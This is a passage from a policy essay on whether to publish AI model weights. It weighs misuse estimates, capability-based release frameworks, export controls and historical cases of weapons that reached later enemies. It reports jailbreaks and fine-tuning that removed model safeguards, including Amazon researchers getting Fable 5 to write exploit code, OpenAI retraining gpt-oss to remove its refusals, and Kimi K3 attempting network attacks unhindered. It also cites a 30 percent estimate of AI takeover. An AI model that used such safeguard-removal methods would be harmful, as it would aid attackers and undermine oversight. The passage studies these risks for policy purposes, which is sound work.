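Commey adds that a hostile actor may not need the withheld model at all, because it could build its own, steal one or use a foreign release. In Commey's baseline, which uses illustrative numbers, a sophisticated adversary takes about 1.05 years on average to find an adequate substitute, and defenders spread across many small organizations take about 1.43 years. If substitutes turn up at a constant rate, a sophisticated adversary has about a 15 percent chance (exp(−0.95 × 2)) of still lacking one after two years. An adversary that turned hostile at that point would gain from having kept the published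 weights only in those cases.

The result is very different for Commey's opportunistic attackers, who have few resources and almost no other way to get such a model, so a release gives them nearly its full advantage. Commey also counts irreversibility separately against publishing, because nobody can recall the copies. The paper compares four policies, ranging from a closed service to weights with almost no restrictions, and each is best under some assumptions. One of those assumptions is how much weight irreversibility gets, and estimating how often capable actors turn hostile would be one way to put a number on it.

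### Greenblatt's estimate for biological weapons

Anthropic said that it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt then estimated, in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), that open-weight models with that ability would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if no such model were open and closed models had good safeguards.

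Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. Greenblatt puts the death toll of COVID at about 30 million, and he thinks that such models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33 points, or some pandemics much deadlier than COVID. Greenblatt stresses the possibility of extreme death tolls and calls his estimate quite uncertain.

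The estimate depends heavily on how many would-be bioterrorists are at least slightly competent. One commenter applied the benign-intent argument to amateurs, objecting that terrorists already have many cheap ways to do great damage and rarely use them, which suggests that few people want to kill as many as possible. A reply agreed that the small number of potential attackers reduces the risk substantially, but argued that a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to produce the low probabilities in the estimate.

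Greenblatt also worries that this number could change. A few widely publicized early attacks might lead other violent people to copy AI-assisted bioterrorism, as has happened with mass shootings in the United States. A fixed yearly rate like the one in the worked example cannot represent this. If each attack inspired an average of 0.5 more, there would eventually be twice as many attacks as without imitation. If each inspired 0.9 more, there would be ten times as many. A closed provider could tighten its safeguards after the first attack, but published weights would still be available to imitators.

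Greenblatt thinks such open-weight releases would be harmful if nothing else were at stake. Valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million, he puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and he doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large.

But Greenblatt thinks much greater dangers will come from later AI systems that can do all human intellectual work, and he gives a roughly 30 percent chance to an AI takeover. Open models let researchers outside the big companies study how to make AI safe, and show the public what AI can do. He thinks these effects probably prevent more deaths than the releases cause. He also thinks people worried about a takeover would hurt themselves politically by fighting the many supporters of open models. He does not campaign for the releases either, because they would mean accepting "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain reduction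 in a future risk.

The benefits in this calculation are hard to check. Another commenter reported that safety researchers had hardly used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If that is typical, publishing the strongest models adds less to safety research than Greenblatt hopes. A further comment raised the case of North Korea, which probably cannot build a leading model from scratch but might be able to retrain one for weapons work. Such a state is capable and has few substitutes for an open model. Greenblatt's estimate is mainly about amateurs, so it does not establish how much such a state would gain.

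His verdict applies only up to a certain level of ability. He expects open weights to become harmful on balance once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or can survive and copy themselves without human help. He also expects the danger from biological weapons to grow a great deal once models can help design new ones. Even below those levels, he would find it unacceptable for a company to publish weights without properly testing them for this risk and seriously trying to reduce it.

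### Which benign-intent arguments survive

The simplest version of the benign-intent argument fails because its premise, that no capable actor wants to cause mass harm today, implies only that none is likely to use the weights for that purpose today.

Even if each capable actor is very unlikely ever to turn hostile, the chance that at least one will can be large. In the worked example, each group has a 99.9 percent chance of staying peaceful in a given year, but there is a 44 percent chance that at least one turns hostile while the weights are still useful to it. Some defenders might instead point to each actor's low risk. This is a better argument because it covers the future, but it still considers the actors one by one.

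The argument is sound if its defender can show that probably no capable actor will turn hostile while the weights remain dangerous. This is demanding when many groups are capable. With 200 groups and a danger that halves every two years, keeping the total chance below 1 percent requires each group's yearly chance of turning hostile to be no more than about 1 in 57,000. The defender would also have to consider wars and other events that could turn many groups hostile at once. With only five capable groups, the limit rises to about 1 in 1,400 a year, so the argument is easier to make for an ability that very few actors can use.

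The deterrence argument must also account for future changes in a state's circumstances. It holds for a state that would still fear retaliation even if it were losing a war or had a new government that believed its attacks would be untraceable. For many states, nobody can be confident of that years in advance.

A defender of release can also accept that some actors will turn hostile but argue that keeping the model closed would not have stopped them. This holds only if those actors would hide their change of intent, would already have learned what they needed, or would have a substitute. The argument is fairly convincing for a large state with its own AI industry, but much less so for a poorer state or for a group that would need a model's help every day while it prepared an attack.

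Greenblatt's position also holds if he is right about the benefits. He accepts that some people will use the weights to kill, so his position does not depend on anyone's intentions being benign.

Most of the surviving versions therefore rely on facts about the model and its alternatives as well as on good will. Even the version that relies only on good will needs an estimate of how often capable actors change their minds, to a precision of perhaps one in tens of thousands a year. Someone who doubts that such an estimate is possible has a reason to leave intentions out of the decision and consider only what the model can do.

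## The view that only capability should be judged

If nobody can estimate future intent well enough, a developer could instead ask how much harm the most capable plausible misuser could do with the weights, and publish them only if society could cope with that harm.

The main argument for this view is that capability is easier to measure than intent. A developer can test a model before release, and outsiders can repeat the tests. By contrast, the worked example with 200 groups depended heavily on how often groups turn hostile, which nobody knows. A company that wants to release a model can also easily persuade itself that its users are peaceful. An honest estimate would require it to rate governments and whole professions by how likely they are to turn violent, which few companies would want to do in public.

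Two works from 2026 describe attackers mainly by what they can do. A developer could use either one to make a release decision without estimating intent, though neither argues for ignoring intent altogether.

### Six attributes of an attacker

James Zhang wrote *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* as a master's project at Tsinghua University. He argues that developers must specify which attacker they have in mind before anyone can properly interpret a safety test. A model that adds little to an expert's knowledge may help a beginner a great deal.

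His taxonomy divides six attributes into 29 tiers. The last column of the table shows one of his two completed profiles, the "Radicalized Graduate Researcher", a microbiologist who works alone.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | The graduate researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types requests into existing AI services | Makes breakthroughs in what AI can do | Tier 2 of 5: runs models independently |
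| Prior domain knowledge | Knows nothing relevant | Has intuitive mastery of the field | Tier 3 of 5: has some specific expertise |
| Organizational capacity | One person or a tiny cluster | An institution of 100 people or more | Tier 1 of 5: works alone |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large permanent facilities | Tier 2 of 4: has access to a university laboratory |
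| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Tier 1 of 5: under $1,000 |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Six months or more | Tier 4 of 5: one to six months |

James Zhang based the money tiers on what past attackers spent, in 2026 dollars. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000, and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its program to make the nerve agent sarin.

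The profile affects which test a developer should run. The graduate researcher already knows microbiology, so James Zhang suggests testing whether a model helps with planning and logistics, using participants with doctorates instead of second-year undergraduates. Developers would learn little about such a person from the trials of novices described earlier. The profile is also flawed, because Zhang describes someone with minimal experience beyond consumer AI services, which fits the lowest tier of technical sophistication better than the second.

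None of the 29 tiers describes the attacker's motive. Motive appears only in the profile's name and in the description of the researcher as ideologically committed. Without those words, the same six tiers would fit many peaceful graduate students with access to a laboratory. Even the time horizon, which James Zhang defines as how long an actor pursues a harmful objective, applies only to someone who already has such an objective. Zhang assumes the actor is hostile and grades only ability. That is reasonable when designing a test, but it doesn't help a developer estimate how many such students exist or how many of them will become radicalized.

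### What developers publish about attackers

James Zhang also reviewed the frontier safety policies of all twelve developers that had published one by April 21, 2026. In these policies, companies explain which dangerous abilities would lead them to add safeguards or withhold a model. Zhang looked for descriptions of people who might misuse AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

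The companies' descriptions of attackers varied widely. The AI company Magic imagined a malicious computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Other companies referred to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia did not describe an attacker in either field.

When the policies mention an adversary's motive, they treat it as given. OpenAI refers to terrorists and professional hackers, and Meta wants to model "competent, incentivized adversaries". None of the passages James Zhang quotes includes an estimate of how likely anyone is to become hostile. In this respect, much of the industry already judges capability alone, at least in its written policies.

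Most of the detailed policies come from companies known for closed models. James Zhang names two Chinese companies, MiniMax and DeepSeek, as major open-weight developers that have mostly not made this kind of disclosure. Yet they have more reason than closed providers to think about attackers in advance.

### Why open weights get a lower threshold

Z.ai has since published a more detailed approach with Concordia AI, an organization that works on AI safety and governance. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, ask developers to consider four dimensions:

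- the deployment environment, meaning where and how people run the model and who oversees them;
- the threat source, meaning who or what could trigger harm;
- the enabling capability, meaning what the model makes possible without additional safeguards;
- societal resilience, meaning how well society can withstand the harm and recover.

A release crosses the threshold when the environment, the threat source and the capability together create more risk than society can absorb. There is no formula for combining the three, and Tse and colleagues recommend judging them as a whole.

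People who hold this view sort potential users by skill and resources, without separating peaceful users from hostile ones. Ordinary users rely on published tricks and ready-made tools for getting around safeguards. Skilled developers can retrain a model on a single machine, and professional teams can modify it much more thoroughly. Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to the original developer's.

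Publishing a model's weights gives people of every skill level access at once. A professional team can remove the model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. The team may not want to hurt anyone and may simply dislike restrictions on what people can ask a computer. This is a good reason to judge a release by its most capable users, even if they are peaceful, because people who intend harm can use their work.

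Tse and colleagues set lower capability thresholds for open-weight models for two related reasons. A closed provider's monitoring and account bans can stop some misuse, so a closed model can be somewhat more capable before it becomes too risky. The provider can also assess the model as customers will use it, with its safeguards in place, while an open-weight developer has to assess what a well-resourced actor could make the model do by retraining it. Tse and colleagues do not say how much lower the thresholds should be.

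The result places a model in one of three zones. Developers can publish green models, should restrict or stage the release of yellow ones, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, and should suspend the release of red ones. If a model turns out to be red after publication, the developer can only rely on the rest of society to respond.

This approach avoids predicting intent, but Tse and colleagues measure resilience only "at the time of release", and copies of the weights last much longer. A country that screens DNA orders and keeps large stocks of medicine may later cut both programs, or a war may fill its hospitals. The same weights could then do more damage even if neither the model nor any attacker had changed. Resilience can also improve, and Tse and colleagues think open models may help defenders improve it. A cautious developer would use the lowest level of resilience it expects while the weights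 remain dangerous. That also requires a forecast, but budgets and hospital capacity are usually easier to predict than a person's future loyalties.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

In 2025, OpenAI tested what a skilled attacker could do with gpt-oss-120b. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) noted in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of recent open models had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the models refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates describe the model as released, but a determined attacker can retrain it. The OpenAI researchers therefore tried to make their own model as dangerous as they could.

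They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, strong training software, the ability to collect specialized data and a computing budget of at least $1 million. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch. They did not estimate how likely such an attacker was to exist.

Removing the model's refusals did not make it less capable. For biology, the researchers also trained it to search the web and to find errors they had planted in laboratory instructions. The retrained model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of the company's biology tests and lower on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

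The retrained gpt-oss model was generally better at biology than the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, but often only slightly. In outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than the DeepSeek model with web access. The researchers had not retrained the other models, so the comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added.

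Retraining made little difference to hacking performance. No model could complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks without hints. The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon, and less because it lacked security knowledge.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group agreed that the retrained model was below the High level, and the findings contributed to the company's decision to publish. Wallace and colleagues write that they gave more weight to marginal risk than in earlier OpenAI releases because the company could do little after publication.

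But comparing each release only with existing models can hide a gradual increase in danger. If each of ten successive open models scores 3 points higher than the one before, every release looks minor, yet the last model is 30 points above the starting point. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. They also thought that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

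About a year later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The test differed from OpenAI's, and the network had no active defenders. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Moonshot published the weights after the assessment, as TechInformed reported.

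Open models are also catching up faster. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking data before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer model. OpenAI's results for gpt-oss are no reason to think current open models are equally safe.

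### Whether a capability rule forbids too much

Defenders of open release warn that a developer who ruled out every hostile use would publish almost nothing, and that a rule that judges only capability comes close to requiring this. A model that finds software flaws for companies to repair also finds them for attackers, and one that helps a laboratory make vaccines may also help it make weapons.

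Better testing would not solve this. James Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2026 that tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programs develop weapons of mass destruction. If developers had to prove that nobody could seriously misuse a model, they might never publish a capable one.

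Judging models by their most capable misuser can also rank them wrongly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five advanced laboratories could each use model A to kill a million people, while ten million members of the public could each use model B to kill ten. A rule based only on the worst single attack would forbid A before B. But if each laboratory and each member of the public had a one in 100,000 chance of carrying out such an attack each year, A would cause 50 expected deaths a year and B would cause 1,000. A would be more dangerous only if each laboratory were more than 20 times as likely to attack as each member of the public.

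A developer could avoid these problems by considering how likely hostile use is, but that brings intent back into the decision, where it arguably was from the start. The word "plausible" in "most capable plausible misuser" already requires a judgment about who might attack. OpenAI's High level for biology also depends on such a judgment, because giving novices the ability to create a biological threat is alarming only if a few of them might use it.

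Supporters of a capability rule can reasonably reply that they can build a cautious assumption about intent into the threshold without forecasting what any particular actor will do. Engineers similarly design a dam to withstand a very large flood without predicting the year it will come.

Suppose a government accepts at most L expected deaths from a release and assumes a probability p that someone will use the weights for a grave attack while they remain dangerous. A model then fails if such an attack could cause more than L/p additional deaths. If L is 100, the limit is 10,000 deaths when p is 1 percent, 1,000 when p is 10 percent, and 100 when the government treats an attack as certain. The government sets p in advance for every release, so the developer estimates only the harm and cannot choose a low p for its own model.

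This removes the need to forecast intent for each release, but somebody still has to choose p. Dam engineers can use records of past floods, and a government would need a comparable record of how often capable actors turn hostile. It would also have to choose a value that suits bad years as well as peaceful ones. If it raised p only after a war began, models approved under the old value would already be in circulation.

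The choice is easiest when a release would give a dangerous ability to a large part of the public. If ten million people had the ability and each had a one in 100,000 chance of turning hostile in a given year, about 100 would do so annually, and a developer could safely assume that somebody will. The chance falls to about one in 20,000 a year if only five laboratories have the ability and the rate is the same. Treating an attack by one of them as certain could mean giving up a very useful model because of a remote danger, unless laboratories and states turn hostile much more often than that.

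## The view that those who control closed models may change too

The case for withholding a dangerous model assumes that the developer will use its continued control of the model well. Defenders of open release can answer that companies and governments change too, so a provider's good record doesn't guarantee its future behavior any more than a laboratory's peaceful record does. A provider that serves everyone today may later censor answers, exclude a country's citizens or threaten to cut off a customer, because it has new owners or its government forces it to.

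On this view, permanence is partly an advantage, because someone with a copy of the weights can keep using them whatever the developer later decides. Brooks had this in mind when he warned of dependence on a few closed providers, as did Alexander when he wrote in Astral Codex Ten that open weights might keep users "free yeomen".

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The best evidence for the argument comes from June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos went only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

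After the government learned of this, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on June 12 to bar foreign nationals from using either model without an export license, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people.

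Anthropic's later tests found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's line of open-weight models. Every model it tested could reproduce the code. If these results are right, the government withdrew the models it could, but similar help remained available from Kimi K2.7, which nobody could recall.

The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. The department had also advised in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

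The government did not publish the order or its reasons, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* found it unclear why officials had singled out Anthropic. Some people suspected a grudge. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labeled the company a "supply-chain risk" after Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare, according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

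On June 26 the department allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. A new filter blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government early access to future models, along with computing power to test them. OpenAI had agreed to a government request to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

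Both sides can cite this episode. Anthropic recalled a closed model within hours, which no open-weight developer could have done. But someone outside Anthropic made the decision without explaining it, and a measure aimed at foreigners also cut off Americans. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on June 9, a hostile intelligence service and a hospital in Toronto would both have kept their copies.

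### The open letter of July 2026

Microsoft's open letter in favor of open weights followed on July 24. Its signers include Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir, but not Anthropic. They argue that organizations building on AI don't want to be locked into one provider or lose what they have built, and that open weights let these organizations adapt a model and run it wherever they need to. They say a handful of closed models would be "single points of failure" that could be breached, misused or fail in ways outsiders would not detect. They also want the government to help startups and researchers get computing power.

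The signers concede that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They do not consider what happens if a peaceful user later turns hostile. They also do not mention the June order, which illustrates their point about control better than any example they give. Many of them sell chips, cloud services or software for running open models, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome.

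*Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, an online essay, warns that a government able to hold back new models could use the delay to make developers change how those models describe the world. The essay gives no evidence that officials made such a demand in June. But a government would not need to make one openly if developers knew that their next release depended on official approval.

### Countries that build on foreign weights

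Governments that cannot build a leading model have the most to fear from exclusion. In February 2026, Lawfare (2026) described many countries as hedging in case Washington restricted access to AI or used their dependence as leverage. In June 2026, the Commerce Department excluded all their citizens at once.

The day after the order, Z.ai, a competitor, released GLM-5.2 and promoted it as a model that any business could download and run in any country. Sakana, a Japanese competitor, advertised a model free of export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, treat these announcements as responses to Washington and expect the lost trust to be hard to repair. Z.ai could not have built its model in a day, so the order probably affected the advertising more than the product. Still, Saif Khan, an expert quoted in Axios' *China's AI progress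 strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), thought much of the world would now lean somewhat more toward Chinese open-weight models.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Most countries with model projects adapt existing open weights to their own languages and needs. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* found that 14 of the 25 projects that disclose their starting model used Meta's Llama. These include Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, Greece's Krikri and Chile's Latam-GPT. Few projects used Chinese models before 2025, but by August 2026 CNAS (2026) counted them in six countries.

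The supply of such models now looks less certain. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models, up to a ban on public release. On October 16 the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. In CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published that month, Vivek Chilukuri saw the proposal as a sign that Beijing might be moving away from its longtime support for open weights. Such a shift would matter a great deal to countries that depend on foreign models.

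AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft would cover the deployment abroad of models containing restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. It would therefore restrict only the kind of access that China cannot later withdraw. The ministry also promised simpler licensing for open-source exports. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Cheung and Wang expect China to keep releasing basic models freely while it reviews frontier models and keeps the most sensitive at home.

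The controls would not cover technology that is already public, so a Thai or Ugandan project built on Alibaba's Qwen would keep its model whatever the final rules are, but it might never get a better version.

A country that has the weights is still not fully independent, because it needs chips, electricity and engineers, and a foreign government can restrict the chips. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, warns that Chinese models carry the Communist Party's information controls wherever people adopt them. Users can try to train these controls out, much as attackers train out safeguards, but they first have to notice them. Chatham House sensibly concludes that relying on foreign open models is significantly better for middle powers than relying on foreign closed ones, but may still leave them dependent.

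### Zuckerberg's argument and Meta's change of course

In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and other institutions with a lot of computing power can keep bad actors who have less in check. If he is right, wide access need not favor attackers.

This is plausible for ordinary cybercrime. A bank that can run a thousand copies of a model to search its own software for flaws has an advantage over a gang that can afford ten. It is less convincing for biology. In his July reply to the open letter, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that open weights give customers more control, but worried that an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while defenders would need years to protect everyone.

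Zuckerberg also assumes that the institutions with the most computing power will be the ones restraining bad actors. If a government with large data centers turns hostile, its computing power helps it attack. Other governments would then want good models of their own, which is a reason for wide access, but they might have to defend themselves against an opponent with the same weights and more chips.

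Meta's policy changed within two years. The company kept its Muse Spark model closed in 2026, and its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the model was "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form. Before Meta added safeguards, the model crossed the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological capabilities, as Chavez (2026) notes in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. Meta also kept version 1.1 closed, but by August it planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, according to Tech Policy Press.

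The governments that had built on Llama kept their models throughout these changes, which is probably the clearest example of how permanence benefits users. If Meta had offered Llama only as a service, they would have had to worry about every change of policy.

### Opening later and closing later

Because released weights cannot be recalled, keeping a model closed seems to preserve the choice of whether to release it, which gives waiting an option value. But that choice belongs to the developer, so users benefit only if the developer still wants to release the model when the time comes. By then, the developer may prefer to sell access or may need a government's permission.

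In the earlier example with two periods, waiting was worth 9 units and publishing at once 7, assuming the developer would publish if nobody had turned hostile. If the probability that it would still want to publish in that case is only q, waiting is worth 9q, which is better than publishing at once only if q is above 7/9, or about 78 percent. A developer could make its promise to publish later more credible by committing to a date and letting an independent tester decide whether the model is safe enough, but a government could still overrule it.

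An owner's mistake in keeping a model closed is still easier to correct than a mistake in releasing its weights. A competitor may publish something similar within a year, or new managers may change the policy. But if published weights reach a government that later starts a war, no change of policy will retrieve them.

The exception is a government that uses its exclusive control of AI to make its power permanent. Its citizens could not count on a later government to reverse the decision. Amodei worries more about this kind of outcome, in which an authoritarian state gains lasting military superiority or represses its people far more deeply, than about misuse by terrorists or criminals.

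### Whether the two risks cancel

The risks of releasing weights and of keeping them closed do not necessarily cancel out, partly because they fall on different people. Losing access to a closed model harms its users, while most victims of a biological attack would never have used the model that helped cause it. A company that demands permanent weights for its own security is therefore asking strangers to accept some danger, while a government that keeps the weights closed is asking users to depend to some extent on whoever controls the model.

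The harm in June was modest for most people, who lost Fable 5 for 19 days but could still use Anthropic's older models or a competitor's. A country whose hospitals and tax offices all ran on one foreign service would suffer much more from a shutdown, and the threat of one could be enough to coerce it. Published weights protect well against that threat but poorly against Amodei's worst case, because an army with a better, secret model would still have the advantage over people with an older open one.

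Openness can even help an abusive government, because a developer that has published its weights cannot refuse anyone the use of them, including its own country's next government. Anthropic was able to refuse the Pentagon certain uses of Claude because it controlled access to the model.

Restrictions on closed models are common, since the US government limited the models of two leading companies within a month. Grave attacks with released weights are likely to be much rarer but could do far more damage. In the worked example with 200 groups, the closed provider stopped half of the groups that turned hostile, so publishing the weights added about 0.29 percentage points to the chance of a successful attack. If the attack would kill a million people, publishing the weights adds about 2,900 expected deaths. At Greenblatt's values of $1 million to $10 million per life, the expected loss is $2.9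 billion to $29 billion.

Suppose that over the same years one withdrawal of the closed model would cost 200 million users $20 each. The total of $4 billion is within that range. If the worst attack would kill only a thousand people, the expected loss from publishing falls to between $2.9 million and $29 million, far less than the loss from the withdrawal. These numbers are invented, and publishing would spare users the loss only if they could run the model themselves or find another host. But the comparison suggests that the controller's possible change of intent is a strong reason to publish ordinary models and a weak one to publish models that could help kill millions.

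Users can also protect themselves without the most dangerous weights, for example by using several providers. If each of three providers had an independent 5 percent chance of cutting off a customer in a given year, the chance that all three did so would be about 1 in 8,000. If all three were American and a single government order could cover them, that chance might be close to 5 percent again. A foreign customer therefore needs providers under different governments and the ability to switch between them quickly.

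Developers could also publish models somewhat behind the best closed ones. A tax office that loses its usual service can probably manage with a model from last year. People defending computer networks may not be able to, because attackers will use the newest model they can get. A fixed delay on its own is also unsafe, since a model six months behind the frontier in 2027 may be more dangerous than the best model of 2026. Özcan and colleagues propose deciding how open each model should be through a rigorous assessment of its risks. Users would then have permanent copies of the models that pass, and would depend on a provider's continued goodwill only for abilities too dangerous to publish.

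## How often capable actors turn hostile

In the worked example with 200 groups, the risk depended heavily on whether each group's yearly chance of turning hostile was closer to 0.01 percent or 1 percent. Nobody keeps a register of capable actors and their intentions, so an analyst has to estimate the rate from individual cases and from counts of related events, such as wars and coups.

### Iran after the 1979 revolution

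The United States gave Iran a small research reactor in 1967, when the country was an ally ruled by Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi. According to NTI's *Tehran Research Reactor (TRR)*, the delivery included 5.58 kg of highly enriched uranium and shielded rooms for handling radioactive material. PBS's *Timeline of Iran's Nuclear Activities* (2010) records that the two governments initialed a broader nuclear agreement in January 1978. A year later a revolution drove out the Shah, and by November 1979 militants were holding American diplomats hostage in Tehran.

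The US government had not expected Iran's revolution. President Carter called the country an "island of stability" at the end of 1977, and in August 1978 the CIA judged that it was not even in a pre-revolutionary situation. Historians have studied the intelligence failure ever since (McGlinchey and Murray, 2017).

After the revolution the United States stopped supplying highly enriched uranium, but it could not retrieve what it had already sent. The American fuel was still in Iran in 2006, according to the Chicago Tribune's *U.S. provided nuke reactor and uranium* (2006). Between 1988 and 1992 Iran secretly experimented with reprocessing material it had irradiated in the reactor. Reprocessing can extract plutonium for weapons. Iran later enriched uranium to 20 percent, saying the reactor needed fuel.

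After the revolution, its leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, said nuclear weapons were un-Islamic and dismantled most of the Shah's program, as The New York Review of Books recounts. His government revived it in 1982. The secret experiments began 21 years after the reactor arrived. Someone who had correctly predicted the revolution could still have been wrong about Iran's nuclear aims for several years.

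Iran had also ordered 80 F-14 fighters and 633 long-range Phoenix missiles for $2 billion. By the time the Shah fell, it had received 79 of the aircraft and 284 of the missiles, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Persian Cats* and Iddon's *The Saudi F-14*. The United States kept the rest. Iran also never received the radar planes or the 160 F-16 fighters that Carter had agreed to sell it.

Getting back the delivered jets was much harder. American officials feared that seizing or destroying them would make the new government permanently hostile. In March 1979 Iran offered to sell back the whole fleet, but the United States would not pay what the Shah had paid, and the hostage crisis ended the talks. Departing American technicians sabotaged 16 missiles, but an Iranian officer told Smithsonian magazine that Iran later repaired all of them with parts stolen from the US Navy.

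Iran flew the jets mainly against Iraq, which invaded in 1980. A shortage of trained mechanics cut the number of working jets from about 60 to 25 by 1986. Some were still at a Tehran airport in June 2025, when Israel bombed them.

### Stinger missiles in Afghanistan

From 1986, the CIA supplied Afghans fighting the Soviet occupation with Stingers, which are shoulder-fired, heat-seeking anti-aircraft missiles. The journalist Steve Coll puts the number at 2,000 to 2,500 in his history *Ghost Wars*, though some other estimates are about half that. Pentagon and CIA officials had objected that terrorists might get the missiles or that the Soviet Union might copy them. The Reagan administration decided that hurting the Soviet army was worth the risk.

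After Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, the fighters and the United States no longer had a common enemy. Gulbuddin Hekmatyar, whose party had received a large share of the American aid, sided with Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War and fought American troops after 2001. Jalaluddin Haqqani, another CIA-backed commander, joined the Taliban in the mid-1990s.

In the 1990s, the CIA tried to buy back the missiles with about $65 million from Congress, offering roughly $80,000 to $150,000 for each one. It has never published how many it recovered. A commonly repeated figure of about 300 may be the number the money was meant to buy. Coll reports that about 600 Stingers were still missing in 1996, roughly a quarter of his estimate of the total. Iran had acquired some of them, and the Taliban refused to sell theirs.

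The officials who objected to supplying Stingers were right that some recipients would become enemies, but the disaster they feared did not follow. No leftover Stinger is known to have brought down an American aircraft during the 2001 invasion of Afghanistan. The United States could also reduce the threat by buying missiles back, because a commander who sold his missile no longer had it. A developer could not do the same with released model weights, since the seller could keep a copy.

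### Aum Shinrikyo and Bruce Ivins

Shoko Asahara opened a yoga school in Tokyo in 1984 and gradually turned it into a religious sect, Aum Shinrikyo. In 1989 his followers murdered a member who wanted to leave. Later that year they killed a lawyer who was helping members' families, along with his wife and baby son. Asahara and 24 followers ran for parliament in February 1990 and lost badly. Within months the sect was trying to produce botulinum toxin, a deadly poison.

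Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons failed, but the sect had more success with the nerve agent sarin. Masami Tsuchiya, a young chemist who had joined in 1989, led that work. The sect killed eight people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994. In March 1995 it released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

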